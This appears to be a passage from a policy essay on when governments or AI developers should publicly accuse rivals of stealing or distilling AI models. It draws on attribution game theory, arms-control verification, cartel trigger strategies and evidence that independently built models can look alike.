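Other thieves also learn that theft is safe when it goes unpunished. A bipartisan group of senators wrote to the president that the lack of clear consequences for cyberattacks had "served as an open invitation" to foreign adversaries. The House Select Committee on the CCP finds that "weak enforcement and limited penalties fail to deter violations" in both chip smuggling and distillation. McGuire thinks China would comply with an AI agreement only if it feared "detection and reprisal."

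In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) work out how far this reasoning holds when the victim can't be sure who did it. They had cyberattacks in mind, which include stealing model weights from a server.

Their model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender sees only a signal, such as a server address, a piece of malicious code or nothing unusual, and then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. A possible attacker gains x if it attacks and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, whether or not it attacked. The defender loses K if it is attacked. It gains y, a number between 0 and 1, by retaliating against the guilty party, and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one.

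The defender therefore retaliates when it thinks a suspect's probability of guilt is above 1 − y. This is the F/(F + M) threshold again, with F = 1 − y and M = y. An attacker attacks when x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. If that risk is 10% when nobody attacks and 60% when it attacks, it attacks if x is above 0.5.

The defender can make three errors:

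- A false alarm is a signal of an attack when none took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party.
- A detection failure is an attack that the defender doesn't notice. Iran blamed faulty parts and poor engineering while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking its centrifuges.
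- Misidentification is blaming the wrong attacker for a real attack. In 1998 the Pentagon attributed a series of intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

An AI model that was built honestly but resembles another can cause a false alarm. Failing to notice a copy is a detection failure, and blaming one rival for another's theft is misidentification.

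### Why suspecting one party emboldens the others

Suppose one of two rivals, A or B, stole a model, and the evidence is four times as likely if B did it as if A did. If A and B steal equally often, B is 80% likely to be the thief. If A steals three times as often as B, the same evidence makes B only 57% likely (odds of 4 to 3). An accuser who requires 70% confidence accuses B in the first case and nobody in the second. In the second case, B has less to fear and steals more, which in turn makes A look less guilty. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga says that when Americans expect attacks to come from Russia, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia."

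Attackers can best avoid blame by imitating the suspect with the worst reputation. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Peter Singer and Allan Friedman, quoted by Baliga and colleagues, point out that hackers elsewhere have reason to work through Chinese computers, which "also enables Chinese actors to deny responsibility." If a government blames Chinese laboratories for every lookalike model, theft becomes safer for everyone else, including American companies.

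### Why too much certainty can weaken deterrence

In an example with a single attacker, x is 1/3 and y is 1/2, so the defender retaliates when guilt is more likely than not. A suspicious signal follows 75% of attacks and appears 25% of the time when there was no attack. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks 25% of the time and the defender retaliates after two thirds of suspicious signals. At that attack rate, a suspicious signal leaves the defender exactly 50% sure of guilt. Attacking raises the risk of retaliation by (0.75 − 0.25) × 2/3 = 1/3, which is exactly what the attack is worth to the attacker.

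Then the defender learns to recognize a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of all attacks. Half of all attacks still produce only the ordinary suspicious signal, and false alarms stay at 25%. The defender has better information, yet attacks rise from 25% to 33%. The ordinary signal used to be three times as likely after an attack as without one, but now it is only twice as likely, because the defender identifies some attacks by the snippet instead. This makes the defender reluctant to act on the ordinary signal, and the attacker takes advantage. In O'Neill's example, a better test raised cheating but the observer still gained. Here the defender loses overall if an attack harms it by more than the 1/2 it gains by hitting back at the right party.

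This is the best formal argument for acting on incomplete evidence. A defender that always waited for the snippet would raise the attacker's risk by only 25 percentage points, which is less than the attack is worth, so it would face an attack at every opportunity. A developer could make the same mistake by hiding a watermark in its outputs and then ignoring every lookalike that lacks the watermark.

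The model does not support careless accusations, though. Its defender acts when 50% confident of an attack only because the example treats a false accusation and a missed attack as equally bad. If a false accusation were worse, the defender would need more confidence before acting. Fewer false alarms also strengthen deterrence. If the suspicious signal in the original example appeared 12.5% of the time without an attack instead of 25%, attacks would fall from 25% to about 14%, because each alarm would be stronger evidence of an attack and staying innocent would better protect against accusation.

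Detecting more attacks can backfire if the defender can't tell who is behind them. In another of the paper's examples, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate after apparently Saudi attacks, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure about apparently Israeli attacks too. Iran ends up retaliating against nobody, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

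A defender that can commit in advance to a retaliation policy does even better, partly by ignoring weak evidence. In an example with one weak and one strong signal, a defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time after either signal. A defender that commits in advance retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one, because the threat prevents so many attacks that most weak signals are false alarms. Baliga and colleagues use this result to argue against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. Blaming Beijing for whatever a Chinese company does would be a similar policy with the same flaw.

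Another result is that giving the defender a milder way to respond can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender may choose it instead of a harsher one. A public accusation is one of the mildest responses. It adds to deterrence if the defender would otherwise have stayed silent, but may weaken it if the defender would otherwise have imposed sanctions. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October, after months of public accusations, the United States had not used its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named, against any Chinese developer over distillation.

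All these results treat the harm from a mistake as fixed. The model includes no pledge that a false accusation could destroy, and no later round in which an innocent party that has suffered retaliation decides it may as well steal.

### Refusing to sign what nobody can check

Some people who fear missed violations would rather have no agreement. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a May 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank, advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing. It argues that a compliant AI program looks the same as one that violates a treaty, so a formal limit would bind only the party that honors it. It cites two precedents. Japan withdrew from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, after the other members had planned their fleets around its limits, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons program while belonging to the Biological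 Weapons Convention of 1972.

The second example fits the worry about hidden violations much better than the first, since Japan left openly and battleships are hard to hide. Neither fits a no-theft pledge very well. Unlike a limit on ships, a no-theft pledge requires a country to give up only what it would have stolen. If its rival cheats, the country is hardly worse off than it would have been without the pledge, unless the pledge led it to relax its security.

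Dewey also complained that Moscow could check American compliance with arms control by reading the newspapers, while Washington had no similar way to check Soviet compliance. With AI models, the advantage is partly reversed. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Americans can examine them directly, while Chinese investigators can only query closed American models.

A pledge that nobody can fully verify can still state a norm. It gives governments an agreed description of what is forbidden, and an official who objects to a planned theft can cite it. McGuire expects China to break AI safety commitments, but he calls the 2024 US-China statement that humans will always decide on the use of nuclear weapons "a sensible and important step." That statement came with no inspections, though McGuire doesn't think it is a template for harder agreements. R Street accepts voluntary norms, so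 its objection to an unverified no-theft pledge may be mostly to having governments sign it. Signing does raise the stakes of an accusation, because a government that accuses a signatory of theft is also accusing it of breaking its word.

### Acting on a suspicion without announcing it

A company that suspects a theft can change its passwords, restrict access to the weights, block suspicious accounts and watch its servers more closely without proof against anyone. If better security costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss from a real theft, it is worth buying when the suspicion is more than 2% likely to be true. The same company might reasonably want to be 80% or 90% sure before it names a culprit. Much of the urgency in the case for accusing early comes from the need for defense, which can start the same day without an accusation.

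American policy in 2026 included both kinds of response. The House Homeland Security Committee separately recommends stronger defenses and imposing costs on illicit extraction. The agencies' advisory names companies, but it also recommends protective measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a proposal in Congress to draw up federal guidance and bring industry together on defense. According to Zhou, Anthropic responded to suspected distillation partly with technical changes, including a feature that stops users from editing the conversation history to extract the model's reasoning.

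Security measures also harm innocent people. Honest customers lose the ability to edit a conversation, or lose their accounts because those accounts resemble a distiller's. Fedasiuk warns that making every model impossible to distill would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of every other developer. Still, these harms are usually small for each person and easy to reverse, and a company can restore a blocked account more easily than a government can withdraw an accusation of theft.

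Those who want early accusations reply that if better security is the only response to theft, a thief can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. McGuire doubts that the United States can fully stop illicit distillation, so he wants to penalize those who do it. Better security also does nothing about weights that have already been stolen. Both points are right, and they are reasons to punish a thief once the evidence against that thief is good enough, but they don't make weak evidence stronger.

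A victim can also protest privately instead of staying silent or making a public charge. This lets the victim show a thief that it has noticed, and gives an innocent government a chance to investigate and answer without losing face. The victim does not have to reveal its sources, and it can warn other developers about the thief's methods without naming a suspect. But a private protest does very little harm to a thief, and one who expects nothing worse will probably carry on.

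## The case for demanding strong proof before accusing

A private protest does little harm to either a thief or an innocent developer. A public accusation can badly harm an innocent developer, and those who want strong proof think most of this harm comes after the accuser has moved on. If they are right, F, the harm from a false accusation, is much larger than M, the harm from a missed violation, and an accuser should say nothing in public until its evidence is very good.

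### How one mistaken charge leads to others

Suppose two states have signed a no-theft pledge and both have kept it. One then accuses the other of theft because their models look alike. The accused government investigates and finds nothing. It gave up the chance to steal partly to avoid being treated as a thief, and now it is being treated as one anyway. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* uses the term "tacit bargaining" for a state's attempts to influence another's choices through its behavior rather than through diplomatic exchanges. Keeping a pledge that nobody can check is bargaining of this sort, and like deterrence, it works only if the other side treats restraint differently from theft.

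A falsely accused government may retaliate by making its own accusation, penalizing the accuser's companies, or starting to steal models itself. It may also become more secretive. Rivals can search published weights for resemblances to their own models, so a false accusation gives the accused country's developers a clear reason to stop publishing theirs. The next time the accuser suspects theft, it will have only the models' answers to examine, and it will make more false accusations and miss more real thefts. It may also take the new secrecy as a sign of guilt, so that the same test result leaves it more confident that theft occurred.

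Neither side now expects the pledge to protect a lead, so each tries to stay ahead by building faster. The accused side also prepares for a cutoff of chips or software. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes mistrust, which is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, from misperception, which is imperfect observation of what the adversary does. A false accusation starts as misperception and leads to mistrust.

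Several of these steps happened between the United States and China in 2026. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American officials amplifying companies' reports of model theft, and Chinese authorities telling users to uninstall Anthropic's models. China was also moving toward keeping its most capable models closed, which would stop American investigators from examining their weights. But MacCarthy attributes the Chinese measures to fear of surveillance and cyberattacks, and the companies' reports may have been true. The episode is therefore better evidence that suspicion leads to restrictions than that false accusations do.

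A false accusation also makes later, true ones less believable. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has stolen a model, and believes that the government accuses 80% of thieves and 5% of innocent companies. When the government accuses the company, the ally becomes 87% sure of its guilt. If an earlier false accusation has convinced the ally that the government accuses 20% of innocent companies, the same accusation makes it only 63% sure. An ally that wants to be 75% sure before joining sanctions would join in the first case but not the second.

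How much this argument should raise the threshold depends on what a false accusation could damage. There is no pledge today for it to end, so F consists of lost credibility, retaliation and harm to the accused developer. If both sides signed a pledge they valued, F would rise, and an accuser should want more proof. The argument also requires the accused government to believe that it is innocent, and a government that doesn't know what its own companies did may be less offended.

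### A pledge that ends at the first charge

Suppose that the pledge ends as soon as either side accuses the other, that nobody steals anything, and that ten new models a year look suspicious enough to test. If the test wrongly flags 5% of honest models and every flag leads to an accusation, the pledge has about a 60% chance of lasting one year (0.95^10), a 36% chance of lasting two, and an 8% chance of lasting five.

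Reducing the error rate to 1% would give the pledge a 90% chance of surviving one year and a 61% chance of surviving five. A 90% chance of surviving five years would require an error rate of about one in 500 models. The accuser could also require a second kind of evidence before making a charge. If account records wrongly seemed to confirm one false flag in ten, the rate of false charges would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and the pledge would have a 95% chance of surviving a year.

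These figures assume that the test's errors are independent. If many laboratories train on the same popular dataset, false alarms will tend to cluster. The chance of a year without any would then be above 60%, but the test might also flag several models from one country at once, which would look like an organized campaign.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that somebody cheated or only that customers bought less. The firms therefore agree that if the price falls below a set level, called the trigger price, they will all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

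In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, so every price war punishes firms that kept to the agreement, and they all know this. They still respond to low prices with price wars because otherwise each firm could cheat safely and would do so. An agreement that nobody can fully verify may therefore need some undeserved punishment to survive, so never responding to ambiguous evidence in order to avoid false accusations could weaken the agreement.

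The parties can still choose how long the punishment lasts. In Green and Porter's model, adapted to a pledge, the value of the agreement to a party that keeps it is

g / (1 − β + (β − β^T) × a)

Here g is what the pledge is worth to the party each year, β is how much the party values next year's benefits relative to this year's, and a is the yearly chance of a false charge. The pledge is suspended for T − 1 years after each charge. The table uses a β of 0.9, so a pledge with no false charges would be worth ten years of benefits, and a 50-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of a charge if the party steals. It gives the largest gain from a theft that the threat of suspension would deter. Both results are in years of benefits from the pledge.

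| Wrong flags per honest model | Response to a charge | Value of the pledge | Largest theft deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pledge ends for good | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 5% | Three-year suspension | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 5% | One-year suspension | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| 1% | Pledge ends for good | 5.4 | 2.4 |

A shorter suspension preserves more of the pledge's value but deters less theft. Reducing false charges improves both, because a party has more to lose by stealing when honesty is likely to keep the pledge in force. In this example, cutting the error rate to 1% and keeping the harshest penalty preserves more value and deters more theft than a three-year suspension with the less accurate test.

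Green and Porter believe that American rail freight in the 1880s fit their model quite well. Porter's estimates for the industry roughly match a cartel with one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks. On that reading, an agreement can survive repeated punishment of firms that did nothing wrong if the punishments are short and everyone understands their purpose.

The last condition is harder for states to meet. The firms in the cartel all see the same price, and none of them takes a price war as an insult. A government that has kept its pledge sees only that another government has called it a thief, and it may doubt that the accuser made an honest mistake. States do have one advantage, which is that a government can penalize one company and leave the pledge in force. Cartel members cannot single out a suspected cheat because they all sell the same product at the same price.

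### Forgiveness after a mistake

The best-known strategy for repeated dealings of this kind is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It handles errors badly. If one player defects by accident, the other defects in reply, the first retaliates, and they can go on punishing each other long after the accident.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested ways to cope with errors using tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. A generous version of tit for tat, which sometimes lets a defection go unanswered, did very well against players that had not adapted to errors. A contrite version did even better against players that had adapted. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without answering it, so cooperation soon resumes.

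An accuser can be generous by letting some doubtful cases go, and contrite by withdrawing a mistaken charge and accepting a proportionate response. But Wu and Axelrod study errors in carrying out a choice, which the player who made them can recognize. An accuser that has misread a resemblance believes its charge is true, so it can be contrite only if an innocent developer has some way of showing it the mistake.

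### What it means to substantiate a charge

Governments have already discussed how much evidence accusations need, mostly accusations of hacking. In a United Nations (2015) report on states' use of information technology, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, noted that accusations of "organizing and implementing wrongful acts brought against States should be substantiated." They added that tracing activity to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. A later group repeated both points in 2021.

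The sentence on accusations appears in the 2015 report's section on how international law applies, not among its 11 voluntary norms, though people often call it a norm. The experts did not say how much evidence is enough or who should see it. Their language would apply reasonably well to a state stealing weights by hacking, but less well to distillation through paid accounts, since states have not agreed that such distillation is a wrongful act.

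Demanding proof is also convenient for a state that steals. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, China was generally the most vocal about evidence and regularly called accusations without proof "irresponsible and unscientific." The same commentary warned that the United States might have to offer more than its previous "trust us" approach. Innocent and guilty states would both support this standard, so a state's support for it reveals little about whether that state is guilty.

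Eichensehr (2020) argues in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* that international law should require a state that publicly attributes a cyberattack to another state to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the charge. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted such a rule, and regard public attribution as a political decision. Eichensehr agrees that a victim may stay silent for political reasons, but argues that if it accuses another state in public, it should substantiate the charge. She also wants attributions to come from many sources, inside and outside governments, rather than from a single international body with a monopoly.

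To let others cross-check its claim about a suspected model, a provider could publish the prompts and scoring method behind its provenance test so that outside laboratories could run it on both models. It could also show account records to an independent auditor, with customers' names removed. Neither step would help much to verify the claim that a government ordered the theft. If the only evidence of that is an informant, Eichensehr's rule would let the accuser publicly blame the company but not the government.

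The legal risk also grows when the accuser retaliates. Eichensehr explains in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* that international law lets the victim of a wrongful act take countermeasures, which are responses that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong government may therefore break the law itself. Many likely responses to model theft, such as refusing to sell chips, may be lawful anyway, so the rule protects a falsely accused state only against harsher ones.

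### When every breach of terms is theft

An accusation can also be false because it mislabels something that did happen. Sokhansanj argues that if every violation of a provider's terms counts as theft, the concept "has no limiting principle." A customer who broke a minor clause would then be as much a thief as a hacker who copied the model's weights.

Sokhansanj reviews the American laws that might make distillation a theft of intellectual property. Copyright does not cover it, because a distiller doesn't copy the model's code, and text written by a machine has no human author. Patents do not cover it either, because learning from a model's answers does not in itself practice a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but a provider gives its model's ordinary answers to anyone with an account.

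The best argument on the other side is that a distiller using thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more than any ordinary customer. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim go ahead against a company that had scraped huge numbers of life insurance quotes from a competitor's website. But that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Sokhansanj thinks the distillation the laboratories have described is very unlikely to support a successful claim under current law, though it might if distillers had obtained hidden reasoning or the model's probabilities for each word.

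Computer fraud law is more promising. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough for liability, but getting around a block with false accounts or borrowed credentials might be. An accuser who alleges only fraud, which is also easier to prove, is therefore much less likely to make a false accusation than one who alleges theft.

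Governments could sign a pledge that explicitly forbids large-scale distillation, and breaking it would be a violation whether or not an American court would call it theft. Sokhansanj's argument applies most strongly where no agreed text defines "theft", as is the case now.

### Asking before accusing

*Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, compares three ways of slowing an arms race: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. An accuser can likewise tighten its own security, signal displeasure through its behavior, or ask the suspect directly. People who demand strong proof before a public charge usually want the accuser to ask first.

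In 1972, under their treaty limiting missile defenses, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, whose delegations met in private. Either side could raise an activity that looked like a violation, and the other could explain it, change it or refuse to do either. An equivalent body for a pledge not to steal AI models would let an accuser ask where a model came from without publicly taking a position on the answer.

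The 2021 United Nations report describes a similar procedure for hacking. A state that has been attacked should notify the state from which the activity is coming, which should acknowledge the message and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. The notice does not imply that the notified state is responsible, nor does acknowledging it imply agreement. The report also includes the results of these consultations among the things a victim should consider before reaching a conclusion. The procedure is voluntary, but it gives a government a way to report an attack coming from another state's territory without accusing that state's government of committing it.

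An accuser could grade its public statements in the same way. The accuser in the earlier example, 64% sure of its case against a company and 45% sure of its case against a government, should not put both accusations in one sentence. It could first ask a confidential question, then publish evidence of copying without naming a culprit, then name the company, and accuse the government only if it has evidence that the government was involved. Each statement would need its own threshold, because some would do more harm than others if wrong. Journalists and politicians may still ignore these distinctions and report a question about a company as a charge against a country.

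Penalties can also vary in severity. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recommends that limits on large training runs be enforced through a rapid challenge process followed by graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending reciprocal market access. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach.

It is uncertain whether Washington and Beijing would discuss model theft in such a forum. Triolo suggests a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on model theft, cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander want something more modest, in which technical experts would regularly share what they know about AI risks and neither side would bargain for concessions. They would consider red lines only after the two governments had rebuilt some trust. They also note that at a 2024 meeting in Geneva, Washington sent technical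 experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade and politics.

MacCarthy and Schonander wrote this before the September agreement on a channel for AI incidents, which gives an accuser somebody to call even though it does not cover theft. They suggest that each side might commit to contacting the other between meetings when something urgent happens. An accuser could use a channel like that to ask quietly about a suspicious model, without any agreement on red lines. It would probably work badly if the same officials were also negotiating over chips, because either side could then use a theft allegation as leverage.

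### What would clear a suspect may also expose it

A private question helps an innocent developer only if the developer can answer it convincingly. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why that can be difficult. A state that submits to monitoring reassures its rival that it is complying, but may also reveal weaknesses that the rival can exploit. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness lets the rival detect enough cheating to deter it while keeping the monitored state safe.

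Their main example is Iraq, which suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have revealed weaknesses in his protection. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons activity to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

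An AI developer has an even more direct conflict than Saddam had, since his secrets just happened to be in the same places as the evidence about weapons. A developer's training records are both the evidence and the secrets it most wants to protect. They might also reveal something embarrassing but unrelated to theft, such as the use of smuggled chips.

Coe and Vaynman's main model leaves out false alarms. They add in a footnote that a modest rate would not change their results qualitatively, but a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that complies may still be punished. A no-theft pledge faces both this problem and the problem of secrecy, since the records that would clear a falsely accused suspect are the ones it least wants to show.

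Verification can be designed to reveal less. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state has complied. A neutral laboratory could similarly compare two models' weights in a sealed room and announce only whether one model derives from the other. Both developers would have to trust the laboratory with their weights, and a spy who got in could take both models.

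Comparing weights would also not settle a charge that the suspect stole a training method or distilled the victim's model, because an inspector would need to see how the suspect trained its model. Daley uses "filterability" to describe monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected party check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other secrets in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture whether the approach would hold up against a hostile state.

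### Does an inquiry only help the thief?

One objection to asking first is that it gives a guilty party time to destroy records, keep training the model until it no longer resembles the original, and sign up customers who will be reluctant to give it up. Asking also reveals what made the accuser suspicious, and a distiller can use that to disguise its next set of accounts.

The accuser can prevent some of the harm of waiting for strong proof. Before it contacts the suspect, it can download the suspect's weights if they are public, or record the model's answers to a large set of test prompts if they are not, and have a third party timestamp the copies. It can block accounts and repair its security on the same day, and set a deadline of, say, 30 days. But it can't stop a thief from using the model in the meantime, and if the thief is about to publish stolen weights, even a week may be too long.

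The accuser can estimate whether the wait is worthwhile. Let d be the share of a charge's value that the delay destroys if the suspect is guilty, and c the share of innocent suspects that the inquiry clears. Assume that thieves never manage to clear themselves, and that the accuser charges everyone who is not cleared. Asking first is then better than accusing at once when

P × d × M < (1 − P) × c × F

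Suppose a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed violation, so that an accuser who can't first ask the suspect to clear itself needs to be 80% sure. If asking is possible, the delay reduces the charge's value by a tenth, and the inquiry clears two thirds of innocent suspects, then the accuser should ask first unless it is more than about 96% sure. Asking can also catch some thieves who would escape under the 80% threshold alone. An accuser who starts out only 60% sure can make the charge if the suspect fails to clear itself, because that failure raises the probability of guilt to about 82%.

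Asking first is useful only if c, the share of innocent suspects the inquiry clears, is larger than d, the share of a correct accusation's benefit lost to delay. If developers can't prove their innocence without revealing their secrets, the inquiry may clear only a tenth of innocent suspects. If delay also loses a tenth of the benefit, asking first has no advantage and the 80% threshold applies again. When the charge is copied weights, a neutral comparison could clear almost every innocent suspect, so the accuser should nearly always ask first. When the charge is a stolen training method, an honest laboratory may have no safe way to answer, and the inquiry may give a thief another month.

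## Why independently built models can look stolen

An honest laboratory's model may resemble the accuser's because it used the same training data and design, trained on web pages full of answers from the accuser's model, built on an open-weight model, or followed a published method. The more often these things happen, the less the resemblance proves. If 90% of stolen models share some feature with the original, but 80% of honest models have it too, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, and the feature is almost no evidence of theft.

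### Shared data and shared design

Most developers train their language models on overlapping collections of public web pages, and nearly all use variants of the same published design, the transformer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are also becoming more alike internally. A model converts each word or picture it processes into a list of numbers called a representation. Two models have similar representations if they place the same items close together, for example "wolf" near "dog" and far from "teapot". The paper reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances they assign become more alike, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. It suggests that all these models are approaching a single statistical picture of the world, much like Plato's ideal reality.

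Later researchers have narrowed this claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" version, in which models come to agree on which items are near neighbors but not on the distances between far-apart items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain that the growth in overall similarity with model size largely disappears after calibration, which corrects for the similarity a score would show by chance. Agreement about near neighbors still grows with model size after this correction.

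That dispute is mostly about whether models become more alike as they grow, but an accuser needs to know how alike two unrelated models are now. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on a standard similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. The design alone made the models look alike, and training made them less similar. A similarity of 0.6 or even 0.8 is therefore very weak evidence of theft unless the accuser also reports what unrelated models of the same design score.

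On January 1, 2026, Ko Seokhyun, the head of an AI startup, used this kind of resemblance to claim that Solar Open 100B, a model by the South Korean startup Upstage, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government program that required entrants to build their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found a similarity of 96.8% in parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small group of numbers that rescale the signals inside a model.

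Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, replied that the matching section was about 0.0004% of the model, and that these weights look alike in any two language models. In Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Kim compares the charge to opening two English dictionaries and pointing out that their contents are similar. Part of the problem was Ko's measure, cosine similarity, which checks whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Two unrelated lists of random numbers that both average 1 and typically differ from it by 0.18 have a cosine similarity of about 0.97, because both averages are well above zero. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts the averages first, is about zero. When Upstage repeated the comparison with Pearson correlations, the patterns did not match. Upstage also showed its training records at a public session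 on January 2, and Ko apologized the next day for having gone public before checking further.

### Shared mistakes and shared phrases

Two AI models can give the same wrong answers without one having been copied from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71, where each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one, compared with 13% and 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Innocent resemblance is therefore likely to be strongest among the leading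 models, which are also the most likely to draw accusations of theft.

Suppose an accuser finds ten questions that both models got wrong, and the two gave the same wrong answer every time. Two related Llama models in the study agreed on 97% of their shared errors, so a real derivative with that rate would match on all ten about 74% of the time. If independently built models picked wrong answers at random from three choices, they would match on all ten about once in 59,000 tries, giving a likelihood ratio of over 40,000 in favor of copying. At the 60% rate that Kim and colleagues measured, the ratio is about 120. Their regression implies a rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, which lowers the ratio to about 16. Even that overstates the evidence, because some independently built pairs agree much more often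 than the average for their accuracy.

In the study, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A private licence would explain such close agreement as well as copying would.

Models also share mistakes on questions whose answers nobody knew when the models were trained. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from rival companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation was just as high after the researchers removed questions whose answers some of the models may have seen during training.

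Resemblance in writing is harder to measure. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that models' answers to creative prompts are much more alike than people's, even across model families. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended questions and found that different companies' models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common. The researchers also asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

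Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the *Hivemind* researchers compared answers to the same prompt mainly with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs of answers that gave different ideas to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the similarity threshold. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell how much of it is specific to AI. An accuser who scores two models' answers to the same prompts can make the same mistake, because answering the same question makes any two texts more alike.

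Both sides agree that models often compare time to a river. In the newer study, 80.5% of 750 metaphors, from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, compared time to a river, and only 2.7% compared it to a calligrapher. An accuser therefore learns nothing if the suspect's model and the victim's both prefer the river. If both choose the calligrapher half the time, about 18 times the rate in the whole pool, the accuser has a reason to look further.

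### Web text full of other models' answers

Unless its developer trains it to say who built it, a language model answers "Who are you?" by continuing the text in whatever way its training made likely. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have posted enormous numbers of chatbot conversations online.

DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained the underlying model only on plain web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which it had not included on purpose. Its researchers also told referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek had an obvious interest in making these claims, and it has not published the training data that would let others check them. It also gets datasets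 from outside suppliers under contract, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, and a buyer may not know which model wrote some of the text.

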